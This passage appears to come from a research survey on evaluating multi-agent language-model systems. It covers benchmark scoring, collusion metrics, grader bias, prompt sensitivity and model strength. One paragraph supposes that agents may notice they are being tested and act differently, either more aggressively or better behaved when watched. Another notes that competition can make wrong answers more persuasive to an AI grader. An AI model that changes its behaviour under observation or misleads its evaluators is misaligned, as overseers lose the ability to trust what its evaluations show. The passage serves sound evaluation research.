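Some benchmarks, such as MultiAgentBench and BattleAgentBench, test both cooperation and competition, but the scores mean different things. A cooperative score usually measures what a group achieves together, so it depends on an agent's partners, while a competitive score such as a win rate depends on its opponents. If every model improves equally, cooperative scores can all rise, but the average win rate in two-player games stays at 50%.

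A model that completes 80% of joint tasks and wins 55% of its games is not necessarily better at cooperating than at competing. These scores also don't show which mode it should use for a new question, unless the benchmark sets the same task in both modes. A high joint score can hide the fact that one agent did all the work, so a useful benchmark would also report how well that agent does alone. Measures used to detect collusion, such as regret and coalition advantage, separate the whole team's result from what some of its members gain.

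### Graders, prompts and old models

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers use a language model to grade the results. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of a group's answers are right, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 69%. Now suppose competition makes the group's wrong answers more persuasive, and the grader accepts 40% of them. The measured accuracy rises to 75%, although still only 70% of the answers are right.

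Grading the discussion instead of the answer can also mislead. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of arguments in the puzzle debates. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. But the grader may have rated some arguments highly because their conclusions were right, which would produce such a gap even if sound reasoning had no effect. Over-competition scores are also unreliable if the grader counts ordinary criticism as an attack.

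Prompts that describe different incentives also differ in length, tone and detail, any of which can change an answer. Settings alone can also change results. In Smit and colleagues' chess test, a single agent scored 27% with its best settings and 18% with its median ones, a larger gap than most of those between debate and voting. An experiment can reduce the effect of wording by using several prompts for each mode and checking that their results agree. *When Debate Helps* (2026) includes such a control, comparing a prompt to verify peers' answers with one to compare solutions and revise if needed.

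An agent may also notice that it is being tested. If a threat to remove the loser from a platform looks like part of a game, for example, the agent may boast or attack more freely than it would when working for a real customer. Or it may behave better because it expects someone to read the transcript. Comparing the same conflict in a realistic job and in an obvious game would show how much this affects its behavior.

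Most of these comparisons used models that are now old or small, and a better model can reverse a result. When agents start out more accurate, discussion has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, as with an assigned critic. If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, it raises one model's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lowers a better model's from 90% to 84%. But a stronger model may also be less likely to give up right answers, so researchers have to measure both rates again for each new model.

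With newer models, the same budget can also let one agent reason for longer before it answers. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models. In the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, multi-agent systems scored 7.7 points higher than single agents when reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but 1.2 to 3.5 points lower when the limit was 500 or more.
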